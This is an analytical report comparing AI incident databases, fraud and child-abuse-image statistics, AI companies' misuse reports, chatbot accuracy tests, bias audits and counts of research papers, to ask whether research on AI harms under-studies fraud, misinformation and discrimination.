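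The discrimination case concerns Workday, whose software helps employers screen job applicants. Derek Mobley sued the company, alleging that its algorithms enabled employers to discriminate against applicants who were Black, over 40 or disabled. Workday denies this. The AI Incident Database's record of the case, *Incident 489*, contains one report, a 2023 article from The Register. An automatic classifier labelled the case as unfair discrimination that an AI system caused unintentionally. The record dates the incident to June 2019, but a second classification on the same page dates it to February 2023.

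The OECD again has three entries for what the AIID counts once. *Workday Faces Lawsuits Over AI-Powered Discriminatory Hiring Practices* (2025) came out in May 2025, *Workday Faces Lawsuit Over AI Hiring Discrimination* (2025) in August, and *Workday Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Discrimination in Job Screening* (2026) the following June, after a federal judge ruled that the company must face the suit. The rationale for the latest entry treats the suit and the ruling as evidence that the harm is real and continuing, although the ruling only requires Workday to defend the suit and doesn't find it liable.

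Repeated entries mean the OECD's totals partly measure how long a story stays in the news. They don't affect the gap that Rao and colleagues reported, which rests on AIID incidents. But the AIID is affected by how easily people can notice a harm, and the two cases differ in this. Somebody at Arup could see that the money was gone, and the police received a report within days or weeks. A rejected applicant sees only a rejection, and if the 2019 date is right, almost four years passed before the press noticed. According to the OECD entry from May 2025, the plaintiffs say they were turned down for hundreds of jobs. All those rejections count as one incident, as does a fraud carried out in one afternoon.

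### Malicious use rises and the other two fall

Recorded AI incidents rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of about 55% each year, according to Stanford University AI Index figures quoted in *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026). Atherton, who edits the AIID, attributes part of the growth to closer media attention to AI, according to Booth's (2026) TIME article, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*.

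The MIT AI Incident Tracker is the best current source on the kinds of harm. It runs AIID records through a language model and now covers 1,600 of them, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* Malicious use is the largest domain, and the vast majority of it is fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The Initiative also reports that about half of all incidents were intentional. Systems that generate video, voices or images account for around half of all incidents. Fraud's share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share for systems that lacked the capability or robustness to do their job fell, according to the Initiative.

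The newest version gives these findings without percentages for each domain, so the latest figure for malicious use is still 57% of 2025 incidents, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*. If the AI Index covers much the same incidents, about 206 of its 362 incidents in 2025 involved malicious use. The remaining 156 or so are only slightly more than the total for all kinds of harm in 2023.

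Booth used the tracker to follow each domain separately and found that reports of malicious use had risen eightfold since 2022, but reports of misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. Some of that fall may be an artefact, because Booth's total for 2025 stops in October. An older edition of the tracker, in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Timeline*, listed both fraud and false or misleading information as subdomains whose shares had risen every year since 2022. The current edition mentions only fraud.

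The AIID's own tally of machine-classified incidents shows the same divergence.

| Domain | Incidents, spring 2025 | Incidents, July 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 157 | 283 | 126 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 200 | 219 | 19 |
| Misinformation | 92 | 109 | 17 |

Malicious use accounted for 126 of the 162 incidents added across the three domains. A change in the classifier between the two dates could explain some of this difference, but the difference is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

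Grouping malicious use, misinformation and discrimination together hides a shift among them. The three made up 63% of incidents in Rao and colleagues' sample and 62% in the July 2026 tally, but malicious use rose from 22% to 29%, while the other two together fell from 40% to 33%.

The change could be enough to remove the gap for discrimination, which makes up 31% of the non-malicious incidents in the July 2026 tally. If that share was the same in 2025, discrimination would account for about 13% of all incidents that year, slightly less than its 15% share of the risks in the MIT repository. Misinformation would account for nearly 7%, still above its 4% share of listed risks. This rough estimate combines two sets of machine labels, but it suggests that comparing frameworks with 2025 incidents would show a very large shortfall for fraud, a modest one for misinformation and perhaps none for discrimination.

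The Workday case is a reason to be cautious about the fall in recorded discrimination. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to date an ongoing case from its earliest documented harm, even when the lawsuit comes later. If a hiring tool discriminated in 2025, the case might not enter the database until 2029, when it would raise the count for 2025. Scams tend to come to light much sooner, so counts for the most recent years will understate discrimination relative to fraud until the later cases are added.

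### Counts made by hand

A language model assigned the labels behind these trends, so it helps to have counts based on human coding. For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University combined the AIID with AIAAIC and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. They left out the OECD's monitor because it is curated automatically and uses a broader definition of an incident. Two of the researchers trained on a tenth of the cases, coded the rest independently and settled every disagreement by discussion. They could assign each incident up to two harms and any number of causes, which they called failure modes.

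Malicious use was a cause in 198 incidents, or 40%. Problems with how developers collected data came next with 86, followed by undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI with 80, and hallucination (false output that a system presents as fact) with 56. The prominence of malicious use is therefore not an artifact of using a language model. Hallucination was prevalent among systems that produce text, while malicious use was the most common cause for every other type of output.

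The study can't show much about discrimination because it covers only generative AI, which leaves out most of the software that scores loan applicants or predicts crime. Its evidence on misinformation is also narrower than the number 56 suggests. All but one of the incidents in which a hallucination harmed someone's rights or civil liberties involved false material presented in court. Courts notice invented cases and write down what happened, but there is usually no such record when a patient takes bad advice from a chatbot.

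When a report didn't say how things turned out, the researchers coded the worst plausible outcome. For example, when a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, they assumed that the advice was wrong and that the user was badly hurt. These assumptions affect the count of harms more than the count of causes.

A larger study, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026), shows how much the results depend on which database is used. It coded 1,331 press-reported incidents, excluding duplicates, in which a child came to harm or plausibly could have. The OECD's monitor supplied 1,143 of them, AIAAIC 141, and the AIID, the database behind most research on AI incidents, only 47, or less than 4%.

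In this collection, malicious use was the main cause of 228 incidents, or 17%. The most common cause, with 398 incidents, was AI violating the norms of its setting, such as a chatbot discussing adult topics with 13-year-olds. Hallucination caused 47. The figure for malicious use is lower than the Carnegie Mellon team's partly because Jiao and colleagues allowed only one cause per incident, while the Carnegie Mellon team allowed several. Still, the children in these cases often suffered harms that people would associate with malice. The most common harm, with 316 incidents, was sexualization, which included fake nude images that classmates made and shared.

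Only nine of the 1,331 incidents are coded as discrimination, stereotyping, stigma or marginalisation of whole groups. Some cases may go unreported because neither the child marked down by a school's software nor any journalist knows it happened. This explanation seems at least as likely as AI seldom discriminating against children.

The coders agreed only moderately well. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for causes. By convention, researchers want at least 0.80 before they draw firm conclusions. Improper and malicious use were among the hardest categories for the coders to tell apart, so even careful human readers disagree about how much malicious use the record contains.

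### Which way the biases push

None of these collections counts the times people used AI without harm, so researchers can't calculate a rate from the incidents, and Atherton and McGregor warn against treating them as one. If AI use grew more than eightfold, reports of malicious use could rise eightfold while the chance that any given use is malicious fell. The research gap therefore can't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous. The missing count doesn't make the gap look larger or smaller, because the gap is a comparison between shares.

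Journalists' preference for novelty probably makes the gap for malicious use look larger than it is. Richards and colleagues note that journalists favour surprising and controversial stories, and a video call full of fake executives was both. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* names deepfake impersonation as something the public may hear about too often. The bias should weaken as deepfakes become ordinary, so fraud's share of the databases could fall even if fraud remains as common.

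Other features of press coverage make the same gap look smaller. A person who loses $400 to a cloned voice rarely makes the news, and such losses appear in crime figures, if anywhere. The AIID also requires evidence that AI was involved. A victim will probably never find out that a scammer used a chatbot to polish an email, so that fraud won't qualify. Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer, and Atherton explains that coverage of a scam on Facebook will implicate Meta without identifying the tools used to make it. The databases probably miss far more fraud than they exaggerate, but that doesn't mean they understate fraud's share of incidents, because they miss most other incidents too.

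The omissions are most likely to matter for discrimination. Victims usually can't compare their treatment with anyone else's, the decisions are made inside organisations, and the strongest evidence is often statistical, which the AIID's editors classify as an "issue" rather than an incident. The missing cases make the research gap for discrimination look smaller than it is. Because shares add up to 100%, they also slightly raise the share of malicious use, which makes that gap look larger. Because cases go unrecorded, the fall in recorded discrimination in 2025 is weak evidence that discrimination became less common.

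Counting events rather than people has a similar effect. Richards and colleagues describe an incident in which scammers posing as Brad Pitt took $850,000 from one woman in France. The Workday incident potentially covers everyone the software screened out. If the databases counted people harmed, discrimination's share would probably be larger and fraud's smaller. Not all malicious use would have a smaller share. Booth cites an estimate that the chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour around the start of 2026, and the AIID guide tells editors not to create a new incident for every image.

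Slow and diffuse harms hardly appear in the AIID and AIAAIC, because both define an incident as an event. The best-known examples, such as job losses and environmental damage, are outside the three harms in the claim, so their absence makes the whole gap look larger, as the earlier recount without socioeconomic harms showed. But the databases also tend to miss slow harms from misinformation, such as a gradual loss of trust in what people read, which has no specific date or plaintiff. Simon Mylius, who developed the tracker, told Booth that misinformation and the erosion of rights are hard to see in any single incident but add up to significant harm. Missing these harms makes the gap for misinformation look smaller, as does counting false answers only when they have consequences.

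The effects of language and geography are harder to assess. Richards and colleagues found that the AIID's reports come almost exclusively from English-language media, and according to the guide, wealthy countries and prominent companies are probably overrepresented. This skews the recorded mix of harms if the mix varies from place to place. Systems that work worse in less common languages presumably mislead and misjudge their speakers more often, and those speakers seldom appear in English-language newspapers. The gaps for misinformation and unequal performance therefore most likely look smaller than they are. The editors' interests also add some noise. Seven incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound, and Richards and colleagues suspect that the number partly reflects which editors were searching.

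Machine labelling can make a gap look larger or smaller. In the earlier comparison, GPT-4o's labels gave malicious use a larger gap than Claude's did, but both put fraud's share of incidents well above its share of research. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says, based on results it has yet to publish, that its current classifier agrees with a consensus of experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. That is respectable, but the child-incident study shows how much two trained readers can differ over whether a use was malicious. Such differences could easily produce a gap of a few percentage points. Fraud's gap, which was ten points in Rao and colleagues' data and has since widened, is much harder to explain this way.

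## Other records of how common these harms are

Crime statistics, abuse hotlines and AI companies' own investigations can include cases that journalists don't find interesting, but only if a victim complains or a company looks for them. These sources mostly cover malicious use. For misinformation and discrimination, the best evidence comes from researchers who test AI systems directly.

### Fraud complaints

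The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts the complaints about online crime that the public sent to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Of 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, 22,364 (2.2%) were related to AI. The people who filed them reported losing $893 million, 4.3% of all reported losses. The center received about 430 AI-related complaints a week, more than the 362 incidents of every kind that the AI Index counted worldwide in the whole year.

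Investment scams account for most of the losses, at $632 million. Criminals advertise fake investments with AI-made videos of celebrities and executives, then use chatbots to keep up thousands of conversations at once. Journalists made the fake video call in the Arup fraud a symbol of AI crime. The closest category to that fraud is business email compromise, in which someone impersonates an executive to get a payment. It had 135 AI-related complaints, compared with 4,356 for investment scams. People aged 60 or over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints and bore 39% of the losses.

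The count could be too high or too low. It probably includes some crimes in which nobody used AI, because the FBI heads its breakdown "AI References", and a victim of a fake "AI trading robot" would naturally refer to AI. It certainly misses victims who had no way to notice the AI. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, a set of OpenAI case studies from February 2026, describes scammers who posed as lawyers offering to recover money lost in earlier scams. They most often used ChatGPT to translate their messages and make them sound like a lawyer's, so the people who received them would just have seen good English.

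The FBI also believes that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved, but its argument is weak. It points out that losses to all investment scams exceeded $8 billion, compared with $632 million with a reported link to AI. The same difference would appear if most investment scams didn't use AI.

The Consumer Federation of America estimated that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is about seven times the FBI's figure, and the federation's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's. The federation appears to have scaled up both FBI figures by the same factor to account for unreported crime, so its estimate can't show whether victims of AI fraud are less likely to report it than victims of other online crime.

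The FBI began recording AI involvement in 2025, so its figures can't confirm the rise in fraud that the databases show, but they do show that the databases contain only a tiny fraction of the cases.

### Abuse images

US technology companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material to a hotline run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than 400,000 in 2025. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a 2025 total of 1.5 million. Most of the difference comes from Amazon, which sent over 1.1 million reports after scanning data for training AI models. Those reports contained nothing that could help police find an offender or a victim.

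| What one counts | Reports in 2025 | Share of all 21.3 million reports |
|---|---|---|
| Any link to generative AI | 1.5 million | 7% |
| The same, without Amazon's 1.1 million | over 400,000 | 1.9% |
| Users who possessed, made or tried to make AI abuse images | over 182,000 | 0.9% |
| Users who made or possessed such images, without the attempts | over 7,000 | 0.03% |

The first row would be a 22-fold increase over the 67,000 reports of 2024, and the third less than a threefold increase. Much of the third row (over 145,000 reports) concerns people who used an AI tool on an existing abuse file without typing a prompt. In another 200,000 reports, NCMEC couldn't tell how the AI was used.

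Companies also seem to report many AI-made files without labelling them as such. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-made, while the companies that sent the files had labelled about 11,000. More than 275 children had been identified as victims by the end of 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life.

British figures also depend on what is counted. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds abuse images and gets them removed, identified 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. That was 14% more than in 2024, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). The number of reports, each of which can cover many images, rose by 154%, from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated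 child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). Those 491 are a very small part of the 311,610 reports that the charity confirmed as abuse material, according to the IWF's *Annual Report 2025*.

In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI.

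Press-based databases could hardly capture the scale of this. Most such images never reach a journalist, and when the press reports a school scandal, it becomes one entry, however many pupils were in the pictures.

### What AI companies find on their own services

AI companies can see misuse that no victim reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams, biology, conventional weapons, and distillation, which means using one model's output to train another. In one case, Russian spies had AI agents check whether security software could detect their malware, and rebuild the malware until it went undetected. In another, a consultant used Claude to build Mali's intelligence service a surveillance platform that covers roughly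 25 million SIM cards.

A person whose phone is on that platform has nothing to report to the police or the press, so incident databases should be expected to miss covert surveillance, which is a kind of malicious use. A case that did reach them would be counted as a single incident.

Rao and colleagues' data include only eight incidents of cyberattacks and weapons, so by that measure researchers gave cyberattacks far too much attention. But this low number also seems to reflect a failure to detect such attacks more than their rarity. Anthropic alone examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and those were only the ones with enough detail for a thorough analysis. An account isn't an incident, and some of these people may have harmed nobody, but these are still hundreds of cases at one company in one year.

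Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws not only on Google's own chatbot but also on break-ins that its Mandiant unit investigated for clients. It describes Google's first case of an attacker with a "zero-day" exploit (one for a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) that Google believes AI helped to develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google may have prevented that by finding it first. Earlier in the year, Google (2026) described attackers who used AI to gather information, write convincing phishing messages and develop malware.

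None of this shows how often misuse happens. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel ones and "aren't typical misuse", so they are biased toward novelty, as the news is. Anthropic is unlikely to write a case study about an ordinary scammer who asks for a more persuasive text message. The line between use and misuse can also be unclear. In five biology cases, Anthropic banned the accounts but doesn't claim that the scientists meant any harm.

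The companies also can't say much about the damage. OpenAI found a network, probably in Cambodia, that ran a fake dating service for Indonesian men and was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month. OpenAI's main evidence was what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, including daily reports with estimates of how much each target could still pay. It couldn't verify the numbers.

Companies also cannot see what people do with models they run on their own computers. The Malian platform works with local models, so Anthropic's ban on the consultant's account did not affect the finished system. As open models improve, the companies' records could show less misuse even as total misuse grows.

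### How often chatbots are wrong

People rarely report a chatbot's false answers to a hotline, so researchers measure misinformation by asking chatbots questions and checking the replies. The largest test on news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31%, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated facts.

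The 20% figure is the relevant one here because a badly sourced answer can still be true. It is a year and a half old and comes from the free versions of the assistants, so current models could well do better.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, runs a harsher test. It asks ten chatbots about false claims that are already circulating, sometimes posing as someone who wants to spread them. In August 2025 the chatbots repeated the false claim 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, so the error rate may have risen because the chatbots became more willing to answer rather than worse at telling true from false. NewsGuard's rate is also no guide to everyday use, because most people's questions aren't designed to draw out false claims.

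Even a low error rate would produce far more wrong answers than the databases have incidents. If people asked chatbots a million news questions a day and one answer in 50 were seriously wrong, there would be 20,000 seriously wrong answers a day. The AI Incident Database's tally has 109 misinformation incidents in total. The difference is mostly due to definition, because the database requires an allegation that somebody was harmed. It is unknown how many of the 20,000 people would act on what they read, or even remember it, and that number can't be calculated from an error rate.

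### AI in elections

People worried more about deliberate fakes during elections, which the MIT taxonomy classes as malicious use, than about chatbots' mistakes. The evidence from 2024, when a large part of the world voted, was mostly reassuring. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed examples collected by the magazine *Wired* and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Some of these were satire, and some were campaigns' own material, such as a candidate's speech in another language. They also judged that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around that year's major elections. That percentage depends on what fact-checkers chose to look at and could recognise, but the true share would have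 to be many times higher to support the earlier fears.

More recent cases are consistent with this. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns from China. In one, people at a private Chinese company posed as Americans and posted comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. In the other, the operators mass-produced cartoons and short comments about US tariffs and technology policy. Most of the posts got little or no response, and OpenAI put both campaigns in the lowest category on a scale of how far such operations spread. OpenAI can only judge the campaigns it caught, which may be clumsier than those it missed.

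These campaigns seem to have failed because they lacked an audience. In its February cases, OpenAI noticed that some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. The popularity of the account that posted them seems to have mattered more than the text. AI makes propaganda easier to produce, but propagandists already had plenty of it.

AI may still be able to change voters' minds. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had Americans talk with a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, which is more than researchers usually find for political advertisements. But the participants had agreed to the conversation, and a campaign would have to get reluctant voters to talk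 with its chatbot. The fakes of 2024 are poor evidence about what would happen if voters started talking with such chatbots on their own.

### An audit of a health care system

Discrimination is the hardest of these harms to learn about from complaints, so audits matter most here. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is now old but remains one of the best. It examines software that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as more nursing time and easier appointments. The researchers had the full records of a system in use, which outsiders rarely get.

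The software gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims. It didn't use race. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the programme, and doctors considered those above the 55th. The researchers had data on 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, from 2013 to 2015.

If the score measured need fairly, Black and white patients with the same score should have been equally ill. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. A Black patient therefore had to be considerably sicker to get the same help. In a simulation that removed this disparity, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

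This happened because the developers had trained the software to forecast costs as a stand-in for illness, and the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of conditions. The cost forecasts were accurate for both groups, so someone who only compared them with actual costs would have found nothing wrong.

Tools of this kind were applied to about 200 million Americans a year, by industry estimates, but an incident database would count the whole case as one incident at most.

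### Matched applications

Other audits change one detail of an input and keep the rest the same. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Wilson and Caliskan put names associated with Black and white men and women on more than 500 real résumés, then had three language models rank them against more than 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85% of the tests and Black-associated names in 9%. These percentages show how often the models favoured each group, not how strongly. The study tested openly available models rather than a commercial hiring product, so it doesn't show how many applicants had lost a job this way.

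A small bias in a busy system can harm many people without any of them noticing. For example, a screening tool might pass 10% of applicants in general but 8% of equally qualified applicants from one group. If 30,000 people from that group applied, 600 of them would miss an interview because of the bias. But the tool would reject 27,600 people from the group in all, and nobody could tell which 600 would otherwise have passed. There would be no identifiable victim for a journalist to interview and no specific event for the AIID to record.

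Cases that regulators bring tend to involve cruder systems. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup, alleging that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company denied wrongdoing and paid $365,000 in 2023. The case covered more than 200 applicants. It came to light because one of them submitted an otherwise identical application with a later date of birth and got an interview. Few rejected applicants would think to do this, and a single repeat application could not have proved a subtler bias.

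Other findings cover more people. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. The commission said the chain's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters thousands of times, more often in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. In 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest. She alleged that its model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate of the college they had attended. As with the cost forecasts in the hospital software, this kind of disadvantage can arise without any data on race.

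### What the databases overstate and understate

The databases greatly understate the number of malicious use cases. The MIT tracker's percentages imply roughly 200 malicious incidents in 2025, and the FBI received over 100 times as many AI-related complaints from the public. The databases also give too much prominence to fake executives and too little to investment scams, abuse images, cyberattacks and covert surveillance. They may make AI propaganda look more effective than it has been so far.

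Chatbots give false answers much more often than the databases suggest, but it isn't known whether the databases understate the harm from those answers to the same degree. Most errors probably don't harm the reader, and a test on news questions won't find the ones that do serious damage, such as errors about medicine.

Discrimination's share of all harm is probably the most understated of the three. A fraud complaint usually involves one victim who knows what happened, while the iTutorGroup case involved 200 people and the hospital software affected many thousands who didn't know. Nobody can calculate a corrected percentage, because there is no common measure for a stolen pension and a missed place in a care programme. But even if discrimination's share of recent incidents is no larger than its share of listed risks, researchers may still be giving it too little attention.

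## What counts of published papers show

Published papers are a more direct measure of research than lists of risks, and four teams have released counts of them since 2025. Discrimination has about the same share of papers as of incidents if AI ethics papers count as AI risk research, but almost no share if only AI safety papers count. Misinformation has a smaller share of papers than of incidents under either definition, though the gap is probably smaller than it appears in the raw numbers. The counts are nearly useless for measuring research on fraud, which accounts for the gap in malicious use, because none of the four teams gave it a category.

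### Papers from five companies and six universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open index of research in all subjects, which the team searched for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "generative model". The team then used a keyword search, followed by a language model, to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability.

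Many papers have authors at several institutions, so the team used fractional authorship. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. A paper with one Stanford author and thirty others therefore adds little to Stanford's total, but the person who led the work gets no more credit than any other author. By this count, the universities have 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527.

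To find out how much of this work concerns AI in real use, Strauss and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts for words connected with eight high-risk areas.

| Area | Some of the search words | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | hospital, clinician, health insurance | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | misinformation, disinformation, phishing, spam | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | finance, financial | 36 | 9 |
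| Accuracy | hallucinations, factual error, coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Influence on behaviour | persuasion, sycophancy, addictive | 16 | 6 |
| Commerce | hiring, recruiting, marketing | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure | auditing, model cards, testing standards | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | copyright law, data attribution | 3 | 2 |

The eight areas together account for about 6% of the universities' papers and 4% of the companies'. Misinformation alone accounts for about 1.5% and 0.5%, respectively.

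Those figures are low for a broad category. The search words cover all false content, deliberate or not, and phishing is a kind of fraud, so the misinformation row includes some research on malicious use. But the team didn't search for "scam", "deepfake" or "impersonation", so a paper on voice-cloning scams would count only if its abstract also mentioned phishing or misinformation. The keyword "financial" presumably brought in irrelevant papers too, such as those on forecasting share prices.

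The 4% is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, including those on making models faster or more capable, which nobody would expect to discuss misinformation. The team's own summary, AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), seems to misread it as a share of their safety output. It states that 96% of that output covers only concerns that arise before release, such as alignment (training a model to behave as people intend) and benchmarking.

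Strauss and colleagues also give the percentage of each area's papers that they classified as safety and reliability research. Applying those percentages to the table gives about 114 of the 693 safety and reliability papers from companies and universities together, or roughly one in six. This is a fairer figure for safety research than one in twenty-five and suggests a much smaller gap, though it is a slight overestimate if some papers match two areas.

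Safety and reliability research made up 38% of the misinformation papers, so anyone who looked only at safety papers would miss most of what these institutions publish on misinformation.

The team also put each safety paper into just one of eight categories, including ethics and bias, and concluded that bias "now only receives attention from academic researchers". "Only" is probably too strong, because a company paper that tested a model for bias along with other faults would most likely go under testing and evaluation. Even so, most published research on bias in generative AI clearly comes from universities. The companies publish plenty of other safety research, which makes up about 17% of their papers and 12% of the universities'.

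This is nearly the reverse of what Rao and colleagues found in model cards, where developers mention bias more than anything else. The two findings are compatible, since most of those warnings are copies, while a study of who was harmed takes months and may embarrass the company that pays for it. (Strauss and colleagues put much of the pattern down to commercial motives and to outsiders' lack of data.)

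### A larger count at ten conferences

For the newest count, *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) collected 69,290 main-track papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025: four on machine learning, three on language processing, and three on ethics and society. They wanted to test whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people. They argue that it doesn't, and that the field's idea of catastrophe leaves such harm out. Their counts are useful even to readers who reject that argument.

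A language model read each title and abstract and put the paper into one of four classes:

- AI ethics, meaning research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions.
- AI safety, meaning research on understanding the most capable systems, keeping them under human control and preventing their misuse, including work on catastrophic risks.
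- Reliability and explanation, mostly for narrower systems.
- Everything else in machine learning.

In a second pass, a related model coded the ethics and safety papers in detail and dropped those where ethics or safety was only a side note. That left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers, or 6,408 in all.

Safety research grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when it overtook ethics research. The number of ethics papers also rose, from 318 to 1,213, because ethics stayed at around 5% to 7% of the total while the conferences almost tripled in size. At the machine learning and language conferences alone, though, ethics had fallen to 4.2% of papers by 2025.

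Fairness stayed near 40% of ethics papers throughout, which implies that the number of fairness papers almost quadrupled, from roughly 130 in 2020 to 490 in 2025. Their share of ethics and safety papers combined still fell from about 36% to 19% over the same years.

### Papers compared with incidents

The next table compares Silva and Oduro's counts for the whole period with the incident shares from Rao and colleagues. The last two columns give coverage ratios, with research measured by papers in the first and by entries in risk frameworks in the second.

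| Subject of the papers | Papers (of 6,408) | Share of papers | Share of incidents | Ratio, papers | Ratio, frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and discrimination | 1,778 | 27.7% | 27.5% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| Privacy and surveillance | 976 | 15.2% | 8.2% | 1.86 | 1.42 |
| Misinformation and public discourse | 187 | 2.9% | 12.9% | 0.23 | 0.45 |

The shortfall for discrimination disappears, and the one for misinformation doubles. Both results are less certain than they look, because the categories used for papers don't match those used for incidents.

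The incident figure for discrimination includes toxic content, which makes up nearly 8 of the 27.5 percentage points. Silva and Oduro's fairness category covers unfair allocation, stereotyping and social bias, and systems that work worse for some groups. Research on stopping chatbots from producing abuse probably falls mostly under their safety category, in work on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and safeguards. Without toxic content, discrimination makes up 19.7% of incidents, and the ratio rises to 1.4.

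The problem is worse for misinformation. Most of the incidents in that domain involve false statements by AI systems, such as invented court cases. Papers on making language models more truthful often fall in the third class, whose full name in the study's appendix is "Truthfulness, Reliability & eXplainable AI", and are therefore not among the 6,408. Strauss and colleagues found almost as many papers on accuracy (52) as on misinformation (61), so including such work could perhaps double the count. That would bring the ratio to about 0.45, the same as for the frameworks and still far below 1.

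The table has no row for malicious use because Silva and Oduro have no category for it. Their definition of safety includes misuse, and many of the 422 papers on red-teaming presumably concern it, but researchers who study how to get a model to ignore its safeguards rarely say whether the person doing so would be a fraudster, a vandal or someone making a chemical weapon.

To check the labels, a model from a different developer repeated the classification on samples of the papers. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper 98% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.83 on a paper's broad subject, such as fairness or privacy, but only 0.46 on whether ethics or safety was central enough for the paper to stay in the study. One of the two researchers then judged 131 disagreements by hand and sided with the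 original label in 96. This check would miss mistakes that both models made, but correcting errors of the size it found couldn't reduce the number of fairness papers from 1,778 to a few hundred.

### Does ethics count as AI risk research?

Silva and Oduro told the models to classify papers on social bias in language models as ethics unless they treated it mainly as a safety problem with the most advanced models. Citing the class totals as proof that safety researchers ignore discrimination would therefore be circular, as Silva and Oduro say themselves.

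The study has better evidence, which doesn't depend on how it classed the papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race in the title or abstract, and six of those mention it only as an attribute in a dataset. One safety subject, evaluations of harm and trustworthiness, includes biased and unfair output by definition, but none of its 91 papers discusses race substantially. The study also found 254 papers that focus on race, nearly all classed as ethics. Only three of their abstracts describe racial harm in the language of safety.

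Even if all 91 of those evaluations counted as research on discrimination, they would make up 4.2% of safety papers, while discrimination accounts for 27.5% of incidents, a ratio of 0.15. When ethics papers are included, the ratio is about 1. This difference comes from whether the field is defined to include ethics papers, so better measurement won't remove it.

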